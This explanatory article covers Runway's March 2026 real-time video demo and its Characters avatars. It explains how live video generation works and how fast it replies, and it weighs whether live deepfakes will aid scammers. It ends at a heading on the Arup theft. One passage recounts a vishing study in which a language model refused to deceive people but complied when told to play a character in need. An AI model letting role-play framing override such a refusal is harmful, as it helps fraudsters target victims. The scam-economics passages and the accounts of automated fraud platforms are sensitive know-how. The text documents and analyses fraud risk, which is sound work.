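# Runway's real-time video demo and concerns about live deepfake scams

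## What Runway showed in March 2026

In March 2026 Runway, a company that builds AI models for making video, demonstrated a model that begins showing high-definition video less than a tenth of a second after a user enters a request. Runway developed the model with the chipmaker Nvidia and showed it at Nvidia's GPU Technology Conference (GTC) in San Jose, California. With most AI video tools of the time, a user typed a description (a prompt) and waited from a few seconds to several minutes for a finished clip.

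Technology and photography outlets covered the demo partly as an advance for film and games and partly as a danger, because it could enable a new kind of deepfake. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. An impostor can't use a finished recording to answer a victim's questions, but with a model that produces video while the victim watches, they might be able to hold a whole video call using someone else's face.

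The demo was narrower than that. Runway had released a separate product, Runway Characters, shortly before the demo. That product does hold conversations, and much of the coverage conflates the two.

### The demonstration at GTC

Runway presented the model as a research preview and gave it no name. Creators Toolbox's newsletter item *Runway announces "Real-Time Video Model"* adds that Runway gave no release date or price. The model ran on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform. New Atlas' *Instant, real-time video AI is now upon us, for better and worse* describes the machine as a supercomputer with 36 central processors, 72 graphics processors and roughly 75 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary scammer could own.

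The figure that every report repeated, under 100 milliseconds, is the time to first frame, the delay between a request and the first image of the resulting video. New Atlas compares it with the blink of an eye, which takes 100 to 400 milliseconds. The figure does not measure the frame rate or how long the model can run before the picture degrades. The reports of the demo do not give those numbers or the resolution in pixels. Runway's later material on Characters uses "HD" for 720p, the smallest of the common high-definition formats, so the demo may well have run at that size.

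PetaPixel's *This AI Model Creates Video in Real Time* provides the clearest record of the demo, with images of a woman with shoulder-length brown hair and a black top. In one grid of fifteen frames, she touches her hair and looks in different directions. In another image, she stretches one arm upward and the other out to the side, and the screen around her shows video editing tools and the typed prompt describing that movement. She acted out the prompt almost at once. According to New Atlas, the video started from a still image. An operator could therefore give the model one picture and then direct the person in it by typing.

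Nvidia and Runway presented real-time video as a tool for filmmakers. Richard Kerris, who runs Nvidia's media and entertainment business, spoke about it at a Runway event in New York. Runway's write-up of the talk, *At Nvidia, the Story Is Becoming the Interface*, describes a director giving a new direction and seeing new frames without waiting for a render. The creator newsletter jerrodlew (2026), covering the same event, describes a user trying different reactions with live prompts, then polishing the best version.

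None of these accounts describes the woman speaking or having a conversation. The input was typed text, so the model did not have to process speech or generate replies. No account identifies her as a real person whose likeness Runway had copied, and her image may have started as a photograph of a human model or as an AI-generated picture. The audience at the technology conference knew the video was AI-generated, so the demo did not test whether such video can fool people.

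A fraudulent video call would also need a convincing voice, lips that match it, a way to hear the victim and reply, and a face the victim already trusts. That face is hard to maintain because AI characters tend to drift from their source image as generation continues, according to Interesting Engineering, as cited by PetaPixel. PetaPixel suggested that the technology could lead to someone controlling an AI avatar that responds to a real person, but Runway did not demonstrate anything like this in San Jose.

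### The date and the model

The best available date for the demo is 18 March, during GTC, which ran from 16 to 19 March. It comes from AI Productivity's *Runway and Nvidia Demo Real-Time AI Video Generation Under 100ms*, but this is a minor site and the only one to name a day. Other coverage is consistent with that date but does not confirm it. New Atlas wrote that the demo had happened "yesterday", in an article whose text is undated. RCTV's *AI Video Weekly Roundup* (2026) described the demo on 20 March, and PetaPixel, on Monday 23 March, placed it in the previous week. Nvidia's (2026) account of chief executive Jensen Huang's opening keynote does not mention Runway, which is weak evidence against 16 March. An error of a day or two would not change the order of events.

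Sources also disagree about which model Runway was running. The jerrodlew newsletter calls it Gen-4.5, Runway's main video generator. PhotoWorkout's *Runway and NVIDIA Demonstrate AI Video Generation in Real Time* says it builds on GWM-1, a "world model", meaning a model that simulates an environment and how it changes in response to actions. Runway's *Towards Instant Video Generation* (2026), a technical post from September, fits the newsletter's account better. It explains that Runway makes its real-time models by further training existing ones, and gives Gen-4.5 as the example. The San Jose model was most likely a fast descendant of Gen-4.5, though Runway had not said so explicitly.

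An earlier announcement adds to the confusion. On 5 January, Runway (2026) reported that it had moved Gen-4.5 from Nvidia's older Hopper chips to Vera Rubin in one day. This showed that the ordinary generator could run on the new hardware, but it did not involve live video. RCTV nonetheless took Gen-4.5 on Vera Rubin to be a preview of an unreleased model, while PhotoWorkout listed Gen-4.5 as the model Runway's customers could already use.

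### Runway Characters

Runway launched Characters on 9 March, about a week and a half before the demo. In its launch post, Runway (2026) describes it as a service for building "fully custom conversational characters". A customer supplies a single image, which can show a photorealistic human, a cartoon or a company mascot. The customer then sets the character's voice and personality, what it knows and what it can do, such as opening a support ticket or taking an order. The character talks with the user on screen, with lip movements, gestures and facial expressions both while it speaks and while it listens.

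Runway offered Characters to all customers at launch and named the BBC and Silverside as partners already using it. Developers could build their own characters through an API, an interface that lets one piece of software call on another. Consumers could use ready-made avatars in Runway's web app.

In a technical account published on 4 May, Runway (2026) lists further abilities, several of them directly relevant to impersonation. A character can see the user's webcam or shared screen, speak in a voice copied from an audio sample, and join meetings on Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams, where it sees, hears and responds to the other participants. About 1.75 seconds pass on Runway's servers between the end of a person's speech and the start of the character's reply, far longer than the demo's tenth of a second.

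Runway raised the subject of fraud before the outlets did. In *Building Interactive AI Characters Responsibly*, posted on Runway's site three days after the launch, McDowell (2026) contrasts a pre-recorded deepfake with an interactive avatar that can answer questions and overcome objections as they come up. One of the post's examples is a scammer who poses as a grandchild and can now keep the conversation going. The post concerns Characters and appeared on 12 March, before GTC opened, so it cannot be read as Runway's comment on the San Jose model.

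Coverage of the demo blurred this distinction. PetaPixel described an avatar that reacts to a real person, which resembles Characters more than the demo's silent woman following typed directions. New Atlas imagined future video that reads a viewer's body language, which would require a camera pointed at the viewer. Characters can use a camera, but no report of the demo mentions one. PhotoWorkout's report on the demo quoted Runway's chief executive on GWM-1, the model Runway used to build Characters. The mix-up is understandable because Runway itself treats the two as one line of research. Its September post traces the company's public discussion of real-time generation back to the release of Characters.

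The GTC demo and Characters bear on the risk in different ways. The demo showed how quickly a model could start producing video and change it on command, using hardware that very few people had. Paying customers could already use Characters to get a talking figure made from one image, so Characters alone is enough to show that conversational video avatars were available in March 2026.

| Date (2026) | Event |
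|---|---|
| 5 January | Runway announces that Gen-4.5 runs on Vera Rubin |
| 9 March | Runway launches Characters |
| 12 March | Runway publishes McDowell's post on the risks of Characters |
| 18 March (probable) | Runway demonstrates the unnamed real-time model at GTC |
| The following day | New Atlas reports on the demo |
| 23 March | PetaPixel reports on the demo and raises its use in scams |
| 4 May | Runway publishes its technical account of Characters |
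| 10 September | Runway publishes its technical account of real-time generation |

### Kinds of fake video

Deepfakes range from doctored photographs to forged phone calls. New Atlas gives a typical example from social media, clips of Michael Jordan saying things he never said.

Clips like these are recorded fakes (also called pre-rendered or pre-recorded), which their makers finish before anyone sees them. Another example would be a forged video of a chief executive announcing a merger. Its maker can redo it until it looks right, but the finished video cannot respond to the viewer, even if a scammer plays it into a live video call.

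Live generation means producing video frame by frame while someone watches, so that the video can respond to new input. For example, the movements of the woman at GTC changed as the prompts did. Live generation need not involve people. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (September 2026) describes a model that generates an environment with sound as the user explores it. Live-generated video is a deepfake only when it shows a person doing or saying something they did not.

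In a face swap, software replaces the face of a person on camera with someone else's and keeps the person's movements. Suppose a scammer uses one on a video call to look like his victim's manager. When he turns his head or speaks, the manager appears to do the same. The scammer hears the victim's questions and thinks up the answers himself.

A generated avatar is a talking figure produced entirely by a model, usually from one image, with nobody on camera. For example, a company might upload an employee's portrait to Characters, with the employee's consent, and have the avatar answer customers' questions. The woman in the GTC demo is close to a generated avatar, but in the published accounts she does not talk.

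A voice clone is artificial speech that imitates a particular person's voice. The voice-copying feature in Characters makes one from an audio sample. A voice clone can accompany a face swap or a generated avatar, or be used alone, as in a phone call that seems to come from a relative.

A face-swap scam needs a human performer for the whole call who can speak the victim's language, keep the story straight and act the part. The victim sees and hears any mistakes the performer makes. With a generated avatar, a model produces the movements, and the scammer can direct it by typing, as at GTC, or let software do the talking, as in Characters.

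## How live video generation works and what delays it

A system that runs an avatar on a video call must generate frames as fast as they play and reply soon after the other person stops talking. Runway met the first requirement by changing how its models generate video. Other software causes most of the delay before a reply, so a system could show its first frame within 100 milliseconds and still need well over a second to reply.

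### Why ordinary video models cannot respond

Most AI video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a series of passes, called denoising steps, until a clear picture remains. The model works on compressed frames, called latents. A separate network, the decoder, turns the finished latents into viewable frames.

An ordinary video model refines the whole clip at once, in a series of denoising steps. *Solaris* (Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues, 2026), a Runway paper on software interfaces that a model draws as people use them, puts the number of steps in the dozens. Every frame stays noisy until the last steps, so the first second of the clip isn't ready until the whole clip is.

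The frames also depend on one another in both directions. To generate frame 10, the model uses frame 50 as well as frame 1, so a hand that ends up on a table can start moving toward it early. Researchers call such a model bidirectional, or non-causal. This improves quality because a frame is much easier to generate when the model has both its neighbors, as Amplify Partners' *the infrastructure behind runway characters* points out.

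Generating a whole clip at once also rules out conversation. If a scammer plays a ten-second clip and the victim asks a question halfway through, the rest of the clip can't respond to it, because the model generated all ten seconds before the victim spoke. The scammer would have to generate a new clip while the victim waited. Runway's *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction* (2026) describes the same limit in Gen-4.5, which predicts its entire output at once.

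A faster computer does not remove the delay caused by waiting for audio. *Avatar Forcing* (Ki, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares its conversational avatar with INFP, an earlier system for animating a face during a conversation. INFP computes movements quickly, but it can't start until it has more than three seconds of the conversation, including audio that comes after the frame it is working on. The newer avatar processes the conversation in short blocks with only a brief look ahead, and it reacts in about half a second.

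### How Runway makes a model generate live

Runway's September post on real-time generation describes how the company retrains an ordinary model. Runway first makes the model causal, then distills it so that it needs fewer steps, and finishes the distillation on the model's own output. Alaluf and colleagues list the same stages for Solaris, which Runway built from Gen-4.5. The post describes Runway's general approach and does not identify the model in the San Jose demo.

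A causal model generates each frame from earlier frames only. Ki and colleagues express this as a formula for their avatar's movements. Written out for video in general, it is:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | c₁, …, cₙ) = p(x₁ | c₁) × p(x₂ | x₁, c₁, c₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c₁, …, cₙ)

Here x₁ is the first piece of video, x₂ the second, and so on, and each c is the input that arrives with that piece, such as a moment of speech. The probability of each piece depends only on earlier pieces and on input that has already arrived, so the system can show piece 10 before anyone has said the words that will shape piece 11.

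An autoregressive model generates its output in pieces, using each piece to produce the next. Chatbots produce text this way, a word or part of a word at a time. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes GWM-1, the model behind Characters, as an autoregressive model built on top of Gen-4.5.

In the first stage, which Runway calls teacher forcing, the model trains on real footage and predicts each chunk of a video from the true chunks before it, as *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) explains. After this stage, the model can take new input partway through a video, but it is still slow because every frame needs many denoising steps.

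Distillation speeds up generation by training a quick "student" model to match the results of a slower "teacher". Runway's teacher is bidirectional, so it has the whole clip available, although the student never does. The technique, distribution matching distillation, trains the student to make the same kind of video as the teacher without requiring it to copy particular clips. A third model, the critic, tracks the kind of video the student currently makes, and the training adjusts the student to close the gap with the teacher.

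After distillation, the student model needs only a few denoising passes. Characters takes four passes for each group of four video frames, according to *Runway Characters* (Agarwal, Andeer and colleagues, 2026), an engineering paper that Runway staff published in November.

Runway runs the first part of the distillation with real video as the context, which saves memory and time. The drawback is that the student learns to generate each frame from flawless preceding frames. On a live call, it must continue from frames it generated itself, which may contain a slightly warped mouth or a smudged ear, and its training has not prepared it to do that.

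Runway therefore finishes with on-policy training, in which the student generates whole sequences and each new latent becomes context for the next. The teacher's guidance now applies to sequences that contain the student's own errors, so the student learns to correct a drifting picture. Runway credits this stage with most of the gains from distillation.

Runway got better results by starting with short practice sequences and lengthening them than by keeping one length throughout. When the sequences were long from the start, the student's video had strayed so far by the end that the teacher's guidance was no longer relevant to it.

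The idea of training a video model on its own output is public. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) attributes it to Self Forcing, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025. To keep the computation manageable, Self Forcing treats all earlier chunks as fixed when it adjusts how the model generates a chunk. The model thus learns to continue from flawed earlier chunks, but the training does not directly teach it to make earlier chunks that cause fewer errors in later ones.

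### Error accumulation and drift

Faults matter more in live generation because each frame builds on the ones before it. If the model draws one eyelid slightly too low, the next frame starts from the lowered eyelid and may lower it further. After a few hundred frames of this error accumulation, the person looks different. Runway's September post describes small artifacts that grow into large morphs, and it contrasts video models with language models, which can correct a mistake in later text.

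Agarwal and colleagues measured how fast tiny differences grow by running Characters several times on the same images and speech with the same settings. The videos matched exactly for the first 21 frames, a little under a second, then diverged because of small numerical differences in the computation. After ten seconds, two runs with identical settings differed as much as runs with different settings. None of the videos was necessarily faulty, and their lip-sync scores were nearly the same, but the test shows how sensitive each frame is to the exact details of earlier frames.

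Accumulated errors probably cause the drift from the source image that Interesting Engineering noted in its coverage of the demo. Drift is a bigger problem for an impostor than for a company with a cartoon mascot, because a victim may have known the real face for decades, while few customers would notice if the mascot's ears changed shape.

In an interview by Retta (2026), *Bringing Runway Characters to SIGGRAPH's Biggest Stage*, Katie Lewis of Runway's Characters team says conversations can last 30 minutes or more without degradation. Amplify Partners, an investment firm, puts the figure at more than 40 minutes. Both figures come from promotional material, and neither source explains how degradation was measured. Agarwal and colleagues ran controlled ten-minute conversations with one photorealistic and one non-human character to check whether their speed improvements had harmed lip sync.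 They did not test whether the face still matched the source image.

The design of Characters gives some reason to believe the claim. At each step the model uses the six most recent latents, which correspond to 24 frames, or one second of video, and a block of data that the system writes once, at the start of the session. That block probably holds the source image and the prompt, since the system encodes both at that point. If so, the model can refer back to the original face throughout the call, even though it keeps no direct record of the video from a minute earlier. The September post describes a different design, in which the model keeps every latent it has generated.

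Drift remains a problem for live video. *Trajectory Forcing* notes that colors shift and pictures blur even in models trained on their own output, so the mismatch between training and use can't be the only cause. Alaluf and colleagues list long sessions among Solaris's unsolved problems. A single face looking into a camera is probably easier to keep stable than a scene the user keeps rearranging, which may be why Runway makes stronger claims for Characters than for Solaris.

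### How long Characters takes to reply

Characters plays at 24 frames a second, so the system has about 42 milliseconds to produce each frame. It generates frames in groups of four, with about 167 milliseconds for each group. According to Runway's technical account from May, diffusion takes 151 milliseconds per group, or about 38 milliseconds per frame.

Decoding takes another 119 milliseconds. If the system finished decoding one group before it started denoising the next, each group would take 270 milliseconds and the video would run at about 15 frames a second. Runway avoids this by giving the decoder its own chip, which decodes one group while the other chips denoise the next. The system then finishes a group every 151 milliseconds, the time denoising takes, which is within the 167 available.

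The player holds only a few groups of frames in reserve, and if generation falls further behind than that, the picture freezes. The voice stops too, because each frame carries its own part of the sound. Serious slowdowns seem to be rare. In seven weeks of customer use, Agarwal and colleagues found that 99.5% of sessions lasting at least a second averaged more than 23.5 frames a second.

A system can generate video fast enough for smooth playback and still be slow to react. Agarwal and colleagues tested StreamDiffusionV2, an open-source system that passes each chunk of video through a chain of chips. At a small picture size it produced 30 frames a second, more than Characters needs, but each chunk took an estimated 2.2 seconds to pass through. Characters took about 0.3 seconds on the same hardware because its chips share the work on each group of frames.

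When a person finishes speaking to a character, a voice agent has to work out an answer and turn it into speech. Runway uses another company's voice agent. The video model can't begin animating the answer until the speech starts to arrive.

In the session that Runway reported in May, the voice agent took 1,185 milliseconds and the video pipeline took 567, for a total of 1,752 milliseconds on the servers. Runway adds about 200 milliseconds in each direction for the network, depending on the connection. The response delay, from the end of the person's speech to the start of the avatar's reply, is then:

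1,185 + 567 + 400 = 2,152 milliseconds, or about 2.15 seconds

Agarwal and colleagues found almost the same total delay in a larger sample. They timed 43 exchanges, using synthesized speech for the human side. The median response delay was 2.13 seconds, and the slowest tenth took 3 seconds or more.

| Stage | May 2026, one session | November 2026, medians |
|---|---|---|
| Voice agent | 1.19 s | 1.42 s |
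| Video pipeline | 0.57 s | 0.49 s |
| Network | 0.40 s (estimate, both directions) | 0.19 s (delivery to the user) |
| Response delay | 2.15 s | 2.13 s |

The two columns divide the time differently. The November figures count the voice agent's time from when the user stops speaking, which appears to include the trip to the server. The medians for separate stages also may not add up exactly to the median total. In both sets of figures, the voice agent accounts for more than half of the delay.

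The video pipeline takes half a second, although diffusion takes only 151 milliseconds, because each group of frames passes through several stages. In the November measurements, producing the first denoised group of the reply took 289 milliseconds, including the wait for a group already in progress. Decoding took 117 milliseconds, and the frames then spent 74 milliseconds in a buffer that keeps playback smooth. When Runway's engineers made diffusion even faster, replies came no sooner because the pipeline spent the saved time waiting for the next piece of audio.

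The demo's figure of under 100 milliseconds covered only the time from a typed prompt to the first frame, with no voice agent involved. If Runway replaced the whole 567-millisecond video pipeline in Characters with one that took 100 milliseconds, the response delay would fall from 2.15 seconds to about 1.7 seconds. Even with instant video, the delay would be about 1.6 seconds.

Characters also takes much longer than the demo model to show its first frame. It first has to encode the source image and build its first stretch of video, and Agarwal and colleagues recorded waits of 5.4 to 9.9 seconds from when a server took on the task. A scammer could hide this delay by starting the session before joining the call.

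When a user interrupts, the avatar briefly talks over them because several groups of speaking frames are already on their way to the screen. The last group reached the delivery server a median of 0.78 seconds after the voice agent signaled the interruption.

### How this compares with human conversation

People usually answer each other much faster. The main study, *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers, Enfield and colleagues, 2009), timed answers to yes-or-no questions in video recordings of natural conversations in ten languages. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, according to the review *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were fastest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers slowest, at 469. The response delay of Characters is about ten times the overall average and more than four times the Danish average.

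Other research has found a wider range. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages that found an average gap of only 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* cites an average of 0.75 seconds between question and answer in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, based on 62 cases. It also reports that about half of all silences in the recorded conversations exceeded 0.9 seconds. A two-second pause would stand out less in some communities than in others, but it is far above the average gap in all of these studies.

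The comparison somewhat exaggerates how slow Characters is relative to a person, because its total of 2.15 seconds includes network delay and the human figures do not. With Runway's 400 milliseconds of network delay added to the average human gap, a person on a video call would take about 0.6 seconds to answer a simple question. The avatar would take roughly three and a half times as long.

Runway's researchers treat delays of this size as a problem. Lewis told Retta that even a small delay can break the experience. Alaluf and colleagues say software stops feeling interactive when the delay reaches around half a second, though they were referring to clicks and drags rather than speech.

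People can answer within 200 milliseconds only because they start planning their reply while the other person is still talking. Finding a word and getting ready to say it takes more than 600 milliseconds, and composing a sentence takes well over a second, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*. A voice agent that starts work after the speaker has finished can't save time this way.

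Some AI systems already respond faster than Characters. Agarwal and colleagues cite a test in which Moshi, a speech model for real-time dialogue, began its replies after 0.27 seconds, compared with 1.30 seconds for a commercial voice agent. They also list Wan-Streamer v0.2, a video avatar system with speech built into the same model. Its developers report a delay of about 0.55 seconds, including an assumed 0.35 seconds for the network, for video at a lower resolution than that of Characters. These figures do not always measure the same interval, and a fast reply may be a poor one. Still, they suggest that the two-second delay in Characters comes largely from its voice agent and is not a basic limit of live video. Runway expects the delay to shrink as voice agents improve.

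A face swap doesn't use a voice agent. A human performer can answer at normal speed, so the only delay the software adds is the time it takes to process each frame.

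## The warning that live fakes will help scammers

Several outlets covering the San Jose demo warned that live video generation would help people deceive others, and two specifically mentioned scams. Their short news reports contained little evidence about fraud. A deepfake researcher had given a fuller warning in December 2025, and Runway had published its own on 12 March.

### What the outlets warned about

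New Atlas worried about persuasion in general. Its writer admitted to falling for fake clips on social media more often than before, and expected similar material to begin arriving live. Such video could start from real images, target the person watching and respond to their body language. A sales pitch, for example, might change when the viewer frowned. In May, Runway presented a similar prospect as good news, describing the future of online interaction as video that is "responsive, personalized, alive".

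New Atlas mentioned scammers only to say that they didn't have the technology yet, because the demo ran on a supercomputer. In its view, governments and corporations could already get such a machine, and the hardware would not hold others back for long.

PetaPixel warned that scammers could use an avatar they control to deceive people. It also reported that live generation would make fakes even harder to spot, but attributed this to unnamed "others" and gave no evidence.

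PhotoWorkout, a smaller photography site, made the strongest claims. It wrote that detection tools already struggle with recorded AI video, and that a model fast enough for live calls could enable scams and impersonation on an unprecedented scale. It did not name a tool that had failed or cite a test. It acknowledged that AI faces tend to drift, but expected them to drift less with each generation of models. Neither PhotoWorkout nor PetaPixel quoted anyone who studies fraud.

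AI Productivity treated the demo as a step toward live directing for video editors and did not mention scams.

Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who researches deepfakes, made a similar prediction three months before the demo. In *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, Lyu (2025) expected scammers to start using "responsive avatars rather than fixed videos". Lyu argued that deepfakes were already realistic enough to fool most people on a low-resolution video call, and that live synthesis would make them more likely to evade detection software. However, the article's main evidence of fraud concerns voices, with some large retailers reporting more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day.

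### Runway's own account of the risk

McDowell's post on Runway's site explains the danger in more detail than any of the news reports. Besides the fake grandchild, McDowell describes scammers who pose as bank officials or police officers. These scams rely more on pressure than affection, and McDowell expects a caller who seems live to be more coercive.

The post also says a face might help scammers because people read sincerity in eye contact and attention in a nod. An avatar can produce these signals every time, whether or not it deserves the trust they create. A company that hosts such avatars also has less chance to intervene. It could check a recorded clip before anyone watches it, but a filter can catch harmful live video only after the user has seen it.

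McDowell qualified the warning by saying that, in March 2026, few people would really believe an avatar made with this technology was a person, but that this would "change very quickly". The post was therefore a forecast about impersonation and reported no test of how many people the avatars could fool. Runway had a commercial reason to reassure readers about its new product, so the admission of danger is more credible than the claim that few people would be deceived.

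### The argument step by step

None of the outlets spelled out the whole argument, but it can be put together from what they and Runway wrote:

1. People treat a live, responsive face as proof of who is calling.
2. A recorded fake fails when the victim questions it.
3. Live generation removes this weakness, because the fake can respond.
4. More scams therefore succeed, and people notice fewer of them.

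Suppose a scammer sends a grandmother a fake video of her grandson saying he has crashed a car and needs money. If the fake were live instead of recorded, the scammer could name a hospital when she asked which one he was in, start to cry and beg her not to call his parents.

The coverage gave little support for the claim that people accept a live face as proof of identity. McDowell asserts that humans instinctively trust faces but cites no research. Trusting a face also differs from accepting it as such proof, since a customer can warm to a friendly avatar without mistaking it for a relative.

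The behavior of scammers is better evidence. *Don't be fooled by scammer deepfakes* (St. Clair, 2026), a short piece for Boing Boing, notes that scammers used to give themselves away by avoiding video calls, and that many now use live deepfakes instead. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, draws on interviews with 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, most of them trafficked workers. In these scams, a supposed friend or lover builds trust over weeks of messages, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The paper lists brief "verification" calls with a face swap among the operations' routine uses of AI. Any one victim rarely gets such a call, but scammers would have little reason to make them if seeing a face did not reassure people.

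A scammer can work around a recording's inability to respond by keeping the call short and blaming a bad connection. He can also prepare several recordings. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover AI-powered vishing platform* describes how customers of a criminal service called p1bot play messages in AI-generated voices during a live phone call instead of speaking to the victim. This can work when the conversation follows a script, because a caller posing as a bank employee can predict most of what the victim will say. It would be harder with video, where the face might jump visibly from one clip to the next.

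The silent woman in the demo only partly supported the idea that live generation solves the problem. Runway's characters can talk, but McDowell doubted that many people would mistake one for a human. Lyu thought deepfakes could already fool people on video calls, but was writing about deepfakes in general, including those that copy a real performer's movements. A Runway character also has to be convincing in its timing and in what it says.

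The avatar can respond to questions, but its answers may be wrong. If the grandmother asks for the name of the family dog, its answer will be a guess unless the scammer has researched the family. A confident wrong answer could expose the scam faster than a frozen picture.

The outlets assumed that live fakes would make more scams succeed. They did not compare results with a live face, a recording and no video. A live face would raise the success rate only if scams often fail for lack of one, and a study of phone scams suggests that other things matter more. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (2026), Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues had 4,100 US adults hear or read scam calls with AI or human callers. The best predictor of whether participants would comply was how persuasive the caller seemed. Persuasiveness depends heavily on the story and its delivery,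 which a scammer can improve without video. But the participants only listened or read, so the study can't show how much answering questions helps a scammer.

The outlets also assumed that people would notice fewer scams. PhotoWorkout based this on the weakness of detection software, but a grandmother on a video call probably isn't running any. Recorded fakes are hard to detect, but that doesn't mean live ones are harder, since flaws in live video reach the viewer before anyone can fix them.

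### Why automation could change the scale

In PetaPixel's scenario, a person controls the avatar, while McDowell was writing about Characters, which needs no human operator. Both could make a single call more convincing, but only the automatic version lets a scammer make more calls without adding people. A person steering an avatar has to follow the conversation, so a hundred simultaneous calls need about a hundred people. PhotoWorkout's prediction about scale therefore depends mostly on automation, which the demo did not show.

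In ComNews' *Как ИИ масштабирует телефонное мошенничество в России* (2026), a Russian opinion piece on how AI is scaling up phone fraud, AI systems architect Evgeny Orlov says that scammers automated dialing long ago. They can use ordinary telephone equipment to call a thousand numbers at once and find the few people who pick up and stay on the line. In 2025, the phone company MTS's call-blocking service recorded 3.17 billion blocked unwanted calls in Russia. Orlov argues that AI now removes limits at every later stage of the scam too, including video calls with deepfake avatars.

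A simple formula shows why this matters:

profit per hour = (calls per hour × share that succeed × average gain) − cost per hour

In an invented example, a scammer's callers make ten calls an hour, one call in 200 succeeds, and each success brings in $300. The calls bring in an average of $15 an hour. If the scammer pays a human caller $20 an hour, he loses $5 an hour. If he uses software that costs $5 an hour instead, he makes $10 an hour, or $2.50 if the software is only half as persuasive as the human. Automation can therefore increase fraud even when it makes each call less effective.

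Heiding and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own estimates. Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply with the scam request, and up to 36% said so when the caller posed as a relative in distress. The researchers calculated that scams using human callers paid US wages would lose about $27 an hour. Three of the AI voice systems would make $1 to $3 an hour, and the others would lose money. The researchers see the main risk as cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion.

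These profits are small. The researchers estimate that developing such a system would cost about $16,000, and a single phone line would need 226 to 655 days of nonstop calls to earn that back. But the scammer pays that cost only once. With 100 lines each earning the same profit, the system would pay for itself in two to seven days, provided there were enough people to call. The estimates are based on what participants said they would do after hearing a recording or reading a transcript, and real victims might behave differently.

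Video would add to the cost. Runway's product page for Characters gives a price of two cents to start a session and two cents for every six seconds after that, so an hour costs:

$0.02 + (600 × $0.02) = $12.02

That is several times the hourly profit that Heiding and colleagues estimated for voice calls. A scammer who used an avatar on every call would need the avatar to bring in much more money. Saving it for promising victims would be cheaper, since a five-minute call costs about $1.02.

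Many scammers do not pay US wages either. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI models accessed through an API. The researchers mapped the staffing of one operation, where 87% of the workforce found victims and built trust with them, mostly through text messages. Automating those messages would replace far more labor than using an avatar for the occasional video call.

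The bosses also had a reason to keep people in charge of the last stage, when the victim hands over large sums. One mistake at that point could waste weeks of preparation, so they gave this work to their most skilled staff. Automatic avatars would probably save more labor in scams that take a single conversation, such as a call from a fake bank employee.

### Automated scam conversations so far

Researchers have documented automated scam conversations by phone and text, but the systems they describe do not show the victim a face. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with ViKing, a phone system the researchers built from commercial services. One service transcribed what the person said, a language model wrote a reply and another service turned the reply into speech. The language model refused direct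 instructions to deceive people, but it cooperated when the researchers asked it to play a character who genuinely needed the information.

The researchers recruited 240 people to play employees of an invented company and answer calls from ViKing. The system got sensitive information from 52% of them, including 77% of those who had received no warning about the risks and 33% of those who had received the strongest warning. Each successful attack cost between $0.50 and $1.16. The participants had only fictional secrets to protect, so these rates don't translate directly to real victims. But ViKing did hold phone conversations well enough to extract information, and 68% of participants found the interaction realistic.

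Gressel and colleagues tested whether software could build trust over a longer period. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners they believed were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade them to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% and the humans with 18%. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more. The sample was small, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better.

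By 2026, criminals could buy this kind of automation. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes ATHR, a platform that sells for $4,000 plus 10% of the profits. It emails fake security alerts that include a phone number. When a victim calls, a human or an AI agent answers. The agent follows a ten-part script, describes suspicious activity on the victim's account and eventually asks for a six-digit verification code. One person can run several campaigns at once without trained callers.

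Abnormal AI sells email security, so it has an interest in publicizing the threat. A screenshot of ATHR's control panel showed 243 total interactions and 12 active sessions. This suggests that someone was using the platform, but it doesn't show how many conversations the AI handled or how many victims lost money.

The security company Group-IB found a similar service, Balonx, which scammers use to impersonate banks. According to KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026), a language model conducts the entire call in the synthetic voice of "Carolina", an invented bank representative. Group-IB reports that a subscription for solo operators costs 3,000 Mexican pesos a week. For 6,000 pesos, a customer gets up to eight additional accounts, whose users can each run their own sessions with victims, so some buyers apparently still employ staff alongside the software.

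## The argument that scammers can manage without live generation

Scammers were stealing large sums through fake video calls well before Runway's demo. Some played recordings, and others appeared live using a face swap. If these methods are good enough, a model that generates a responsive person may add little to the danger.

The argument starts from what a scam needs, which is a victim who trusts whoever is asking, believes there is no time to check, and has some way to hand over the money. A familiar face can build trust, but so can a message from a friend's real account, an order from the boss, or two months of affectionate texting. Urgency comes from the story, such as a confidential deal that has to close today. The money goes through bank accounts or a fake investment site. One trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a trading website, including its source code,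 sold for a little over $200.

The fake face therefore only has to look real until the victim stops doubting. The scammer doesn't have to answer questions through the video if there is another way to answer them, such as by text message.

The argument that scammers can manage without live generation is an inference from the cases below. No official or researcher quoted on them says that live generation would make no difference, although several support parts of the argument. Justin Moore of the security company Arctic Wolf, quoted in Otto (2026), *US seizes North Korean hacking infrastructure, $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency*, says that North Korean hackers keep changing their tactics while their goal remains "exploiting trust to lower a target's guard". But Moore also sees a significant evolution in the scale and sophistication of their schemes, so he is not dismissing new tools. Gressel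 and colleagues call romance-baiting scams inherently text-based, and they warn about language models, not video.

### The Arup theft

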